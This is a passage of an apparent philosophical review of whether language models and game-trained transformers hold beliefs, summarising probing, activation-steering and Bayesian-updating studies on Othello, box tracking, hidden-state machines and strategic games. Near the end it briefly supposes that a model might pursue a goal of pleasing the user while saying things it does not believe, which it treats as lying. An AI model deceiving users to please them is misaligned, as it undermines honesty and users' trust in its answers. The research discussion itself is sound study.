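In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, 17 of the 38 heads seem to carry a pointer to the right object, meaning its position in the text rather than the word for it. Oh and Demberg tested this with a second text in which Box S comes first and contains an egg, and Box R comes second and contains a tree. After the swap, Box R contains the egg, the first object in the list. They copied the heads' attention pattern, meaning how much weight the heads gave to each earlier word, from this text into the model's run on the original text. If the pattern points to the first object, the model should now favour "rabbit",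 the first object in the original text. The score for "rabbit" rose by 6.79, which makes its odds against a word with an unchanged score almost 900 times higher. With a control text that had different objects but the same order of boxes, copying the pattern raised the score of the new object by only 0.26.

In another test, shifting the ID that these heads look for moved their main focus to the other pair in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for a random shift of the same size. Also shifting the IDs stored with the pairs to match reduced the figure to 12%, as expected if the heads work by matching IDs. The two Llama models did not show this cancellation, so they probably match the pairs in a different way.

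These texts contained only one relevant swap. The tracing results also held with five boxes and an additional, irrelevant swap, but a series of swaps that build on one another would be a harder test of whether the models can delay computing the effect of the swaps until the question appears.

### Models that combine changes across layers

Some transformers combine a series of changes. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models, mostly one with 160 million parameters, to give the order of three or five objects after each of up to 100 rearrangements. Some models were pretrained on ordinary text, and others were trained from scratch.

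Suppose three cups stand in the order A, B, C:

1. Swap the first two cups: B, A, C.
2. Swap the last two: B, C, A.
3. Swap the first two: C, B, A.
4. Swap the first and the last: A, B, C.

We can also combine the steps in pairs. Steps 1 and 2 together move the front cup to the back, and steps 3 and 4 together move the back cup to the front. These two moves cancel out, so the cups end in their original order. We can work out the effect of steps 3 and 4 without knowing the order of the cups when step 3 begins.

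Li, Guo and Andreas found evidence that the models combine neighbouring steps in one layer, combine the resulting pairs in the next, and so on. In this way, *k* layers can cover about 2ᵏ steps, so seven layers would be enough for 100 steps (2⁷ = 128). As this predicts, probes could read the final order for much longer sequences from later layers than from earlier ones, and copying activations between runs gave a matching pattern. Some models first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders. These models usually did worse than the others on sequences longer than those in training.

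None of the models seemed to go through the steps one at a time. Their middle layers represented the combined effect of recent steps, not the order of the objects at an earlier step. But the correct current order was available after every step, as the updating condition requires.

Differences in training probably explain much of the contrast with the box experiments. These models had to give the current order after every step, so computing it each time improved their score. Training on Othello similarly rewards a network for computing the board after each move. Ordinary text rarely lists the contents of seven boxes after each sentence, so a language model gains little by working them out before a question about them.

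Tang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that their sentences name the objects. A model can find out what is in Box 1 by gathering the sentences that mention it and reading off the objects. But "Swap the first two cups" doesn't identify the cups, so its effect depends on everything that happened before. This can't be the whole explanation, because Oh and Demberg's swap sentence names no objects either and their models still waited for the question, although a single swap left little to combine.

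It also matters whether the order of the changes affects the result. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) examined models' written answers to problems in which people moved by a given number of places. The models often added up all the changes for one person, as in 5 + 3 − 2 = 6, which works because the order doesn't affect the sum. This shortcut doesn't work for swaps, and the weaker models failed to update the positions coherently after them.

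Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether the mechanism they found also operates when models read ordinary language. Researchers could investigate this by fine-tuning a language model on box texts that ask for the contents of every box after each sentence, then repeating Tang and colleagues' probes. If the whole world state became readable, the training would be the more likely explanation.

A model can also track state by writing it down. In *WMIP* (2026), 18 models that had to answer without written steps became less accurate as changes accumulated. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions about where a character would look for an object. The model was right 87% of the time when it wrote out the full state after each line of the story, but 44% of the time when it wrote only what had changed.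 Writing out the state gives the model a summary to start from at the next step, so it doesn't have to combine the whole history at once.

### Is a state assembled on demand a belief?

The case against calling such a state a belief starts from the updating condition. After reading about the swap, a person following the story believes that Box R contains the sock, but nobody has found a state with this content in the models before the question arrives. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes *occurrent* beliefs, which are at the front of someone's mind, from *standing* beliefs, which people keep while thinking about other things. Most beliefs are standing ones because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, only a few can be at the front of our minds at any one time.

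If a model keeps no record of what is now in the boxes, it seems to have no standing beliefs about their contents, only the ability to form them. Similarly, most people could work out whether 91 is prime, but many believe neither answer until they do.

The case in favour is that the state formed at the question does much of what a belief should do. Let *s*(*x*, *q*) be the model's state at the end of question *q* about text *x*. We can then apply the updating condition to this state by adding a new sentence *e* to the text:

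> *d*(*s*(*x* + *e*, *q*)) = what the queried box contains after *e*

In Oh and Demberg's task, adding the swap changes the state correctly, and this state guides the answer. On this view, the state is an occurrent belief, and the activations from earlier in the text are the stored evidence from which the model forms it.

People form some beliefs this way too. Kim and Schuster write that few if any people could remember the contents of all seven boxes, so a fair comparison would let them reread the text, much as attention lets a transformer look back at it. Kim and Schuster had no trouble with the task themselves when they had the text in front of them. Someone who rereads a text to find out what is in Box 6 believes the answer afterwards, even if they had no opinion a minute earlier.

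A defender of standing beliefs in the model could go further and argue that the stored pairs and the swap together determine what is in each box, just as a ledger's opening balance and later payments determine the current balance even if nobody has added it up. Goldstein and Levinstein's worry about probes that compute the board themselves does not apply here, because the model, rather than the probe, computes the boxes' contents and uses the result to answer.

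This argument risks counting too much as belief, because many things follow from a text that a model would never work out or would get wrong. It also needs evidence that the stored information acts as a unit. If it does, editing the information about the swap before the question should change the answers about R and S together. The closest existing test is the copying experiment at the end of the swap sentence, which had a weak effect limited to one box.

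Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, rejects the idea of occurrent belief. He calls what passes through someone's mind a judgment and holds that belief lies in how they are disposed to think and act. On this view, the state a model forms when it reaches the question is at most a judgment. Whether the model believes that Box R contains a sock depends on how it would respond in many other situations. It might believe this before anyone asks, even if it keeps no running record of the boxes' contents.

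The timing seems a weak reason to deny that the state formed when the question is asked is a belief, as long as we do not claim the model held the belief earlier. The content of the state is a more serious problem. When a model leaves a pill out of Box 3 because someone took another pill out of Box 0, the delay does not explain the error. For swaps, the state largely meets the updating condition. For removals, it often seems to meet the condition only because the standard texts never contain two objects of the same kind.

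If a model keeps a running record, a new sentence could also conflict with it. Suppose a hat moves from Box 0 to Box 3, and the next sentence takes it out of Box 0. A reader who has kept track should notice the error before anyone asks a question. Probes can distinguish illegal moves from legal ones in Othello-GPT, and researchers could train similar probes on a language model's activations at the end of such a sentence. The hat would have to move first, because a model could detect a conflict with the opening description without tracking any changes.

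## Decoded beliefs and choices in games with hidden information

The moves of an Othello or chess game determine what is on every square, so a network that represents the board correctly has no uncertainty left about it. Beliefs also combine with desires to guide action, but predicting legal moves gives the network no payoff. The networks that Chawla, Hall and Lovato trained on two sets of Othello rules had to estimate which rules applied, but the estimate affected only their next prediction. Other studies have added uncertainty, payoffs or both.

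### Probabilities of hidden states

The simplest source of uncertainty is a machine with hidden states. Suppose that a machine is always in state 1 or state 2, and at each step it prints a letter:

- In state 1, it prints A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2.
- In state 2, it prints A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6.
- After printing, it switches to the other state with probability 0.1.

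An observer knows these rules but sees only the letters. At first each state has probability 0.5. If the machine prints A, the observer multiplies each probability by the chance of an A in that state, which gives 0.4 and 0.2, and divides by the total. State 1 now has probability 2/3. But the machine may have switched since printing, so the probability that it is in state 1 for the next letter is

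> 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.1 ≈ 0.63

If the next letter is B, the same procedure lowers this to 0.39. The observer needs these probabilities to predict the next letter well. After the first A, for example, the probability of another A is 0.63 × 0.8 + 0.37 × 0.4 ≈ 0.65.

A machine of this kind is a *hidden Markov model*, and the probabilities an ideal observer would calculate at any point are called the *belief state*. This is a technical term, and it doesn't imply that a network encoding the same probabilities believes anything.

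Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers to predict the output of such machines. One machine, Mess3, has three hidden states and prints one of three letters at each step. An ideal observer's belief about the hidden state consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The points that the observer can reach form a fractal. A linear map from the network's last layer reproduced this fractal. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs before fitting the map, all the mapped points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

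In Mess3, the belief state and the probabilities of the next letter carry the same information, so the fractal might reflect only the network's predictions. A second machine separates the two. It prints two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. For someone who knows where each group of three begins, the first bit doesn't help predict the second but is needed to predict the third, so a first bit of 0 and a first bit of 1 lead to different belief states with the same next-bit prediction. The network distinguished such belief states. Distances between its internal states closely matched distances between belief states (*R*² = 0.95), but matched distances between next-bit predictions much less well (*R*² = 0.31). The information was spread over several layers, with no single layer containing all of it.

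Shai and colleagues did not edit these states and acknowledged that they had not directly tested whether the network uses them for Bayesian updating. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, added interventions and tested language models that had not been trained on such machines. They gave six models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 machines, chosen because the models learned to predict them well from the sequence alone. Linear probes recovered the belief states with peak *R*² values from 0.83 to 0.99. When they edited the part of the activations that the probes read, the predictions shifted as the new probabilities implied and stayed about as accurate as unedited ones. Substituting an unrelated belief state made the predictions much worse. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports a similar result for transformers that predict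 the behaviour of interacting agents and encode a separate belief state for each.

These experiments are good evidence that graded states can meet the tracking and use conditions, but the only use they test is predicting the next symbol.

### Three games with something to win

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied language models that had to choose actions for points. They used three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, and three games:

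- In a *repeated matrix game*, the model and an opponent each choose A or B in every round. The prompt gives the payoffs and all earlier choices. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer.
- In a larger version of *Kuhn poker*, three players each receive one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds. The highest card among the players who have not folded wins. The hidden variables are the opponents' cards.
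- In *The Chameleon*, every player except one knows a secret word. Each gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the ignorant player, the chameleon, is. The hidden variables are the word and the chameleon's identity.

The researchers trained linear probes to predict the hidden variables from the activation just before the model chose an action. They called these predictions *internal beliefs*. They also asked the model for its estimates, which they called *verbal beliefs*.

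Sobotka and colleagues describe two gaps, one of which is the *observation–belief gap*, the difference between the truth about a hidden variable and the estimate recoverable from the model. Internal beliefs were closer to the truth than verbal ones for four of the five variables tested. The exception was the secret word, for which they had no trained probe and instead compared the activation with the model's representation of each candidate word.

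This comparison favours the probes, because they learned from many games labelled with the right answers and the models got no such training before they were asked. A more informative control is a linear predictor that received the payoffs and past actions directly, without the model's activations. It did almost as well as the probe at estimating how often the opponent plays A. But it did no better than chance at identifying which of two described types the opponent was, while the probe did much better. The models must therefore have computed some of what is needed to identify the type.

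The probes identified the type less accurately when inferring it took more steps. When the two types differed only in how often they played A, the probes were right more than 75% of the time in the larger models. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type also behaved differently in "red" and "blue" rounds. The accuracy of a nonlinear probe declined in the same way, so the information had probably not just moved into a form that a linear probe cannot read.

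### Measuring how beliefs change

Sobotka and colleagues also tested whether the decoded beliefs change by the right amount. Suppose that type 1 plays A with probability 0.6 and type 2 plays A with probability 0.3. An A is then twice as likely from type 1, so by Bayes' rule it should double the odds in favour of type 1. In logarithms, doubling becomes addition:

> new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(0.6 / 0.3) = old log-odds + ln 2 ≈ old log-odds + 0.69

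If the odds were even, the probability of type 1 should rise from 0.5 to 0.67. Suppose the decoded probability rises only to 0.6. Its log-odds have increased by ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41 instead of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so the update is in the right direction but only about 60% as large as it should be.

The *Bayesian coherence coefficient* is the correlation, over many games, between the changes observed in a given round and the changes that Bayes' rule requires. A model whose updates were always half the right size would still score a perfect 1, because correlation ignores scale. Sobotka and colleagues therefore also reported the slope of the line relating observed to required changes, which would be 0.5 for such a model and 1 for an ideal one.

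In early rounds, internal beliefs changed more coherently than verbal ones, and the slope for Llama in the matrix game was close to 1. The coefficient for internal beliefs later dropped below half its initial value, by round 10 of the matrix game and by the third turn of the other two games. The slope also fell below 1, so the models increasingly underreacted to new evidence.

One possible explanation is that the models represent how often the opponent has played A instead of adding up the evidence for each type. The tenth action changes a running average much less than the second does, but under Bayes' rule each A shifts the log odds between the types by ln 2, no matter when it comes. Whether or not this explanation is right, the decoded states meet the updating condition fairly well at the start of a game and increasingly badly after that.

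### From belief to choice

The second gap is the *belief–action gap*, between what the decoded belief recommends and what the model does. Suppose the model's payoffs are as follows:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Model plays A | 8 | 2 |
| Model plays B | 3 | 6 |

If the opponent plays A with probability 0.7, playing A earns 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 points on average and playing B earns 3.9, so A is the *best response* to this belief. B is the best response if the probability is below 4/9.

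Sobotka and colleagues calculated what the models would have earned by always choosing the best response to their decoded belief. This strategy would have earned more than the models' own play in about 95% of matrix games. Llama's own play closed only 34% of the gap between random choice and the best possible play. Best responses to its decoded belief would have closed 96% of the remaining gap.

The 95% figure may overstate the failure to use beliefs. It compares a player who always takes the better action with a model that gives some probability to each, so a model that chose correctly nine times out of ten would still count as losing. The researchers got the same overall result when they used only the model's most likely action. But they also drew the payoffs at random, so in about half of the games one action has the higher payoff whatever the opponent does. In their sample prompt, B yields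 9.6 rather than 4.2 if the opponent plays A, and 7.9 rather than 4.4 if the opponent plays B. Playing A there is a mistake whatever the model believes about the opponent.

Part of the trouble was that Llama was biased towards the letter A. It often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response, but it gave B a much lower probability when B was best, even if the decoded belief clearly favoured B. The bias towards A remained when the researchers listed B first.

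The models could also play well when probes decoded little about the opponent's type. In one version of the game, identifying the type required using each type's payoffs to work out how it would play. Probes were least accurate in this version, yet Llama chose the best response to the true type 94% of the time. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that Llama may have acted directly on the past moves and payoffs, without representing the type.

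To test whether the decoded beliefs affect choices, the researchers added a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations. They compared the resulting play with the model's play when the hidden variable really had the target value. In the matrix game, steering moved play closer to the target in about 70% of trials, where chance would be 50%. For gpt-oss in poker, it did so in about 50%. Results for The Chameleon were also near chance, but the steering there used the untrained word comparison. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' choices much more than leaving it implicit, but did not consistently earn them more points.

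These models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. The gap was smaller when the researchers tested newer closed models on their stated beliefs. GPT-5.4 mini would have improved its payoff by best responding to its stated beliefs in only 8.5% of two-action games, but in 28.1% of three-action games. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing first, showed little of the letter bias, and their belief updates deteriorated more slowly.

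Sobotka and colleagues define an internal belief as the most accurate estimate that a linear probe can find at the point where the model selects its action. They do not assume that the model uses this estimate, and they caution that it need not be a belief in the sense used in philosophy of mind.

Matrix games would allow a direct test of whether such an estimate guides action as a belief would. Researchers could keep the opponent's past moves fixed and change only the payoffs. If the decoded belief stayed the same while the model's choice changed to suit the new payoffs, and steering the belief had opposite effects on that choice under opposite payoffs, the estimate would be combining with something like a goal to guide action.

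### Why a good probe may steer badly

The weak steering results may understate how much the models use the decoded beliefs, because a probe's direction can be excellent for reading a belief but useless for changing it. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Vilhelmsson Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) found this in the network that Shai and colleagues had trained on Mess3.

The reason lies in how least-squares regression, the usual way to fit a linear map, chooses its weights. If we describe the activations by directions that vary independently, the weight on each direction is

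> weight = covariance with the target / (variance of the direction + penalty)

Ordinary least squares has no penalty on large weights. For example, a network might use a strong direction that has variance 4 and covariance 2 with the target, and not use a faint one that has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Without a penalty, the probe gives the strong direction a weight of 0.5 and the faint one a weight of 10, so steering along the probe's direction mostly changes the faint one. With a penalty of 0.1, the weights become about 0.49 and 0.01, and steering mostly changes the direction that the network uses.

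Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues fitted both kinds of probe to the Mess3 network and used them to impose new belief states. They measured how far the network's predictions after each edit were from those implied by the new belief state.

| Probe | Decoding error | Error after steering |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Penalty chosen by its effect on steering | 0.00399 | 0.002 |

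The probe without a penalty read the belief state over 40 times more accurately than the penalized probe, but steering with it had virtually no effect. More than 90% of its squared weight lay on a single direction along which the activations hardly varied. Steering with the penalized probe mostly worked as intended. Someone who tested only the unpenalized probe would have wrongly concluded that the network does not use its belief state.

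The same thing happened in Llama-2-7B with people's birth years. The researchers copied the part of the activation along the probe's direction from one person's name to another's, then checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match. The error fell by about half with the penalised probe but was the same as with no edit when they used the unpenalised one.

Testing a probe on new data does not always reveal the problem. The unpenalised Mess3 probe still decoded held-out sequences better than its rival. Sobotka and colleagues chose their probes' settings by accuracy on held-out games rather than by effect on play, so the probes' directions may be partly wrong for steering. How much this matters is unclear because most of the probes were classifiers, which the theory does not cover, and some included a small penalty. Balcells and colleagues used ordinary least squares and their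 edits worked, so the failure is not inevitable. The obvious next step is to repeat the steering experiments in the matrix game with directions chosen by their effect on the model's choices.

Sobotka and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that even if a richer state governs the action and the probe captures only part of it, accurate information was still available and the model failed to use it fully. They add that every component of a transformer starts by taking weighted sums of the activation, so it could read whatever a linear probe reads. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that the models waste information, but it does not show that they fail to act on their beliefs. On a functionalist view, the belief would be the state that governs the action, and that state may be less accurate than the probe.

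### Stated beliefs in chess with a hidden king

Researchers cannot probe most closed models, but they can ask a model what it thinks during a game. Joshi (2026) did this in *Confident at the moment of action*, using a chess variant in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. Players can secretly make a different piece their royal piece from their fourth turn, and again after 15 more moves. On every turn, the model gave a move and probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was.

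Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the model Joshi studied most, made 62 captures on squares to which it had given at least a 0.5 probability of holding the royal piece. Only one of those squares held it. Four other configurations of Google and OpenAI models did better, ranging from 2 correct out of 14 to 4 out of 8, but these samples are too small for firm comparisons.

Finding the royal piece may have been nearly impossible. Once the piece could have moved, no predictor that Joshi tested reliably beat a uniform guess, not even one built for the task with access to the game's internal state. We therefore can't fault the model for failing to find the piece, but its confidence was a mistake, because without useful evidence it should have spread its probabilities over many pieces.

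Joshi also checked whether the model acted on the beliefs it stated. Among 91 captures where the model had named at least two possible squares for the royal piece, 73.6% were on a square it had not named. This is weak evidence that the model's actions don't match its stated beliefs, because capturing a piece is often a good move wherever the royal piece is, and the model could list only a few candidates. In one game, it gave probabilities of 70% and 20% to two squares, captured on a third for ordinary tactical reasons, and won because the royal piece happened to be there.

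The study measured only what the model wrote. Sobotka and colleagues' results give some reason to think that a model that reports a bad estimate might contain a more accurate one, but the model in this game may not have contained a good estimate at all.

### Competing answers

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, examined the internal representations of models choosing between two answers. They took a functionalist view, defining beliefs as representations that emerge in response to an input and guide what the model does next. In one example, the prompt says that the capital of France is New York and then asks for the capital. The model reasons in writing before it answers.

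To measure the strength of each candidate, the researchers ran the model separately on the prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x" and replaced the activation at "x" with one from the reasoning. If the model then wrote about Paris, for example, they counted the inserted activation as encoding Paris. A candidate's *belief dominance* is the share of activations that encode it. For questions of fact, the table gives the median dominance of the true answer minus that of the false one.

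| Prompt | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| False answer mentioned neutrally ("New York is a city") | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| False answer asserted | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| Asserted, citing an unreliable source | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| Asserted, citing a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Asserted, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| Asserted, with an instruction to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

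A claim had much more effect than a neutral mention, and a claim from a reliable source had more effect than one from an unreliable source. A state with an evidential role should behave this way. The effect of the instructions is harder to interpret, because an instruction to treat the user as authoritative could count as evidence about who is right or merely as an order about what to answer. In Feng, Russell and Steinhardt's experiments, an order to answer the opposite hardly changed the facts decoded from the text. Belief dominance may partly measure which answer the model is preparing to give.

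The researchers then repeatedly added an activation that encoded the answer the model had not chosen while the model was reasoning. The relative scores of the two answers moved in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, task and answer. Chance would be 50%. A case counted as a success even if the final answer stayed the same.

These edits probably didn't change a belief about France. An activation that makes a model write about New York represents the city, and adding it might make "New York" a more likely answer to many questions. The belief that New York is the capital of France should have more specific effects. If the edited model also placed the French president's office in New York, but still placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris, that would be much better evidence of a changed belief.

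Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also tested whether the models have access to these states, which bears on Stich's requirement that we can normally report our beliefs. They showed each model 30 questions labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to how dominant one answer was, without explaining the labels, and asked it to label new questions. On factual questions, the models were right 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. When the researchers injected the false answer into Gemma's activations and left the text unchanged, Gemma reported that answer as highly dominant on 47% of questions, up from 17%. The models therefore have some access to the states this method measures, but far less than people usually have to their beliefs about capital cities.

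## Arguments over whether these states are beliefs

Philosophers who have written about Othello-GPT mostly agree that it represents the board. Few say it believes anything about the board, and some deliberately leave the question open. Their doubts concern action, desire, isolation from other beliefs, and content.

### Representation and understanding

A language model could in principle be a giant look-up table that stores inputs and returns the output listed beside each one. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that such a table cannot explain Othello-GPT's behaviour. A multiplication table that ends at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12. Similarly, Li and colleagues withheld games opening with C5 from training, so a table of the training games would have had no continuations for them. Their network continued these games almost without error.

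A defender of the look-up table view can reply that the retrieval is approximate. Suppose a program has stored the French for "cat" and "kitten" under the pairs of letters in each word. Given the new word "kitty", it finds that "kitten" is the closest match and answers "chaton". Yetman responds that this program also uses representations, because it compares new inputs with stored representations of their features. This seems right, but it sets a low standard for what counts as using representations. Pairs of letters are much simpler than a board, and Yetman's response does not show that Othello-GPT represents anything more complex.

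Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, has a more precise way to distinguish learning from memorizing. Let *L* be the length of a description in bits. A hypothesis *H* compresses data *D* only if stating the hypothesis, and then whatever it leaves open, takes less space than listing the data:

> *L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*) < *L*(*D*)

The rules of Othello pass this test. If 50 squares are empty and 8 of them are legal moves, specifying the next move takes about 5.6 bits without the rules and 3 bits with them. Othello-GPT also could not have stored a plain list of its training games. Twenty million games of about 60 moves, at 5.9 bits per move, come to about 7 billion bits, while the network's 25 million parameters, at 32 bits each, hold 0.8 billion.

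Neither compression nor legal moves show that Othello-GPT represents the board. Yetman gives the example of Maha, who is asked to collect the children from school while driving home. Arriving home with them does not show that she used a map, because she could have tried every road or taken the correct turns by chance. Yetman therefore relies on the probing and editing experiments, which show that Othello-GPT's record of the board carries information the network can use and helps cause its moves. Yetman treats belief as a kind of representation that must meet further requirements, and does not say whether Othello-GPT meets them.

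In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz consider a sceptical comparison with climate models. A climate model may have no variable for jet streams, yet a well-informed classifier could find them in its dynamics, and we would not conclude that the model understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz reply that linear probes can read the board state from Othello-GPT's activations, that the layout of the probes' directions resembles the layout of the squares, and that editing the represented board state changes the model's moves.

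The last reply is weaker than it looks, because shifting a simulated jet stream would also change the simulated weather. A better reply is that Othello-GPT encodes the board simply, with a separate direction for each state of each square, and that later parts of the network use these directions to find legal moves.

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three grades of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different descriptions of the same thing, state-of-the-world understanding if it represents how things stand, and principled understanding if it has found a general procedure behind many separate facts. They credit Othello-GPT with state-of-the-world understanding. But grades of understanding do not settle whether a system has beliefs, since someone can believe that a fuse has blown while understanding very little about electricity.

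### Is predicting a move an action?

Goldstein and Levinstein hold that language models represent the world. They find evidence that the models' internal states carry information, affect the output, support sensible reasoning and mirror the structure of what they represent. They also argue that training selects these states much as evolution selects traits. But nearly every theory of belief also requires dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider it an open question whether language models have such dispositions.

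Othello-GPT is a difficult case because its output is a list of 60 probabilities. During training, these probabilities don't affect the game, because the next move is already fixed in the record. The network also predicts both players' moves, so it has no side to play for. It can play a game if a program outside the network picks the most probable move and adds it to the sequence of moves.

One reply is that naming a move can be an action, as it is for a person who plays without a board. Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why a person who only ever wrote text could not have beliefs and desires. They also point out that some language models control robots, and others write a program, test it and change their plan when the test fails.

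These replies work better for coding agents than for Othello-GPT. An agent's outputs build on one another, and we can predict many of them from its goal. Neither is true of a network trained on random games, where the moves are legal but not chosen to help win.

A follower of Lewis could still accept the network's predictions as a minimal kind of behaviour, since they depend on its record of the board much as a player's choice of a legal move depends on what the player believes. The predictions are only an approximate substitute for action, because common-sense psychology connects belief to intentions as well as to outputs. An interpretationist would probably have less reason to attribute beliefs to the network, because assuming that it knows the position and wants to name a legal move doesn't help us predict anything beyond the fact that it names legal moves. Someone who thinks that belief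 requires purposeful action would deny that the network has beliefs, however accurate its record of the board.

There is some behavioural evidence that larger models plan. Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments by Mei and colleagues with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. After playing the responder, ChatGPT-3 tended to make higher offers as the proposer. It may have learned something about the responder's position, or it may have been continuing a text in which the fairness of offers had already come up. Goldstein and Levinstein call the evidence from games suggestive but not decisive.

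They also list reasons for caution about agents: users set their goals, new sessions start without memories of old ones, and training may leave a patchwork of competing tendencies. The first two seem like weak objections to the view that agents have beliefs. Employees often pursue goals that someone else has set, and a person with severe memory loss can believe that a kettle is hot. The patchwork is a more serious problem, because an interpretationist cannot work out an agent's beliefs from its actions if no consistent set of goals explains them.

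Goldstein and Levinstein worry most about instability. A small change in the wording of a question can greatly change a language model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal. The closest equivalent in Othello is reaching the same board through a different order of moves. By this measure, the random-game network is very stable, but the championship network is not.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two possible defences of language models. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. These beliefs would be short-lived, but functionalism sets no minimum duration for a belief. Alternatively, a model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say things that differ from what it believes. Any inconsistency could then count as lying, so we need separate evidence of what the model believes, such as Feng, Russell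 and Steinhardt's finding that the decoded facts hardly changed when the model was told to answer the opposite.

### Can there be belief without a changing desire?

Even if we count a predicted move as an action, Othello-GPT always has the same task, which makes it hard to separate what it represents from what it aims at. Suppose Black opens with C5 and the network predicts C4, C6 and E6 for White. It may represent the colours correctly and name White's legal moves, or it may represent every disc as the opposite colour and name the moves that would be legal for Black on that imaginary board. Both explanations give the same predictions in every position.

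Functionalists can use evidential role to choose between interpretations of a state. This state arises when a disc belongs to the player to move, so the natural interpretation is that it represents the disc as "mine". An interpretationist would probably agree, because this interpretation makes the network's states accurate instead of wrong about every disc. We can therefore assign content to the network's states even though its task is fixed.

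It is harder to say whether the network has anything like a desire. Lewis's definition requires a state *y* that combines with belief to cause action. In Othello-GPT, the weights that turn a board into a list of legal moves partly fill this role, but they do so whatever the input. If someone picked up an umbrella every time they believed it was raining, even when they wanted to get wet, we would suspect they were acting from habit rather than from a desire to stay dry.

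Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training gives a network a goal in a clear sense, because it keeps the weights that reduce prediction errors. On some theories, this training history is enough to give the network's states a function. But a heart has the function of pumping blood without wanting to. Similarly, a training goal might explain what a state is for without being a desire that the state combines with.

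The random-game and championship networks seem to offer the missing variation, because they have the same design but learned to predict different kinds of play. The championship network's predictions also depend on squares that do not affect whether a move is legal. Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the network connects facts about the board into a system.

The comparison shows that training can lead different networks to use a record of the board in different ways, but not that one state can combine with different goals in a single network. The two networks have different weights, and the championship network's record of the board is less accurate. The championship network was also trained to predict what strong players do, which is not the same as trying to win. These differences weaken the case for saying that the networks share beliefs about the board but have different goals.

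A better test would train a single network on both kinds of game, with a label at the start of each game. Researchers could then change the label and keep the moves the same. If the predictions changed to suit the label but the record of the board did not change, and editing a disc in that record had different effects under the two labels, something like a goal would be combining with the record. Even then, the label might only indicate who is playing, rather than give the network a goal.

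Karvonen's edits to the skill variable in a chess network raise the same problem. The variable looks more like a belief about the players than a desire to win, because the network normally estimates skill from their moves. Yetman mentions a distinction between representations that should fit the world and those, such as desires, that the world should be made to fit. A skill estimate is wrong if the player is weaker than it indicates, but losing a game doesn't make the desire to win it wrong.

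A functionalist could reply that the variable's effects are what matter, and that raising the skill estimate leads to moves that tend to win. Stalnaker's definition of desire also concerns what a state disposes someone to bring about. But weak players normally want to win too. If lowering the skill variable made the network want to lose, it should look for ways to lose and avoid accidental wins, whereas a network that was only imitating a weak player should make mistakes but still take easy wins. Karvonen's win rates cannot distinguish these possibilities, so skill is at best a rough substitute for desire.

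Othello-GPT has a single unchanging goal, but prompts can ask a language model for different things based on the same facts. A follower of Lewis could therefore conclude that Othello-GPT fills only part of the belief role and that a model following different instructions may fill more of it. An interpretationist can attribute beliefs to a model with a single goal if that goal helps to explain its behaviour. A philosopher who requires beliefs to combine with different desires would not accept Othello-GPT's record of the board as a belief, and would want to see the same edit to a language model's internal state change its answers differently under different instructions.

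### Is the board cut off from other beliefs?

Stich might classify Othello-GPT's record of the board as subdoxastic, since the network uses it to predict moves but cannot report it. Tests of whether training on Othello helps a network learn other tasks about the board have had mixed results.

Yetman argues that a representation should help to explain behaviour across a range of tasks. A map of Toronto, for example, should help its owner get between any two points in the city, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. Othello-GPT does well by this standard, because its record of one disc affects predictions about many squares in positions it has never encountered. But these are all predictions of legal moves, just as the journeys are all navigation, so whether they count as one task or many depends on how we define a task.

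Yetman accepts that there is no universal standard for how robust behaviour must be. If we want to explain why Saul is good at making friends, for example, there is no point in testing whether he can befriend jellyfish. For Stich's purposes, however, the range of behaviour matters a great deal, because a belief about where Union Station is could help someone find it, win a quiz or decide where to live.

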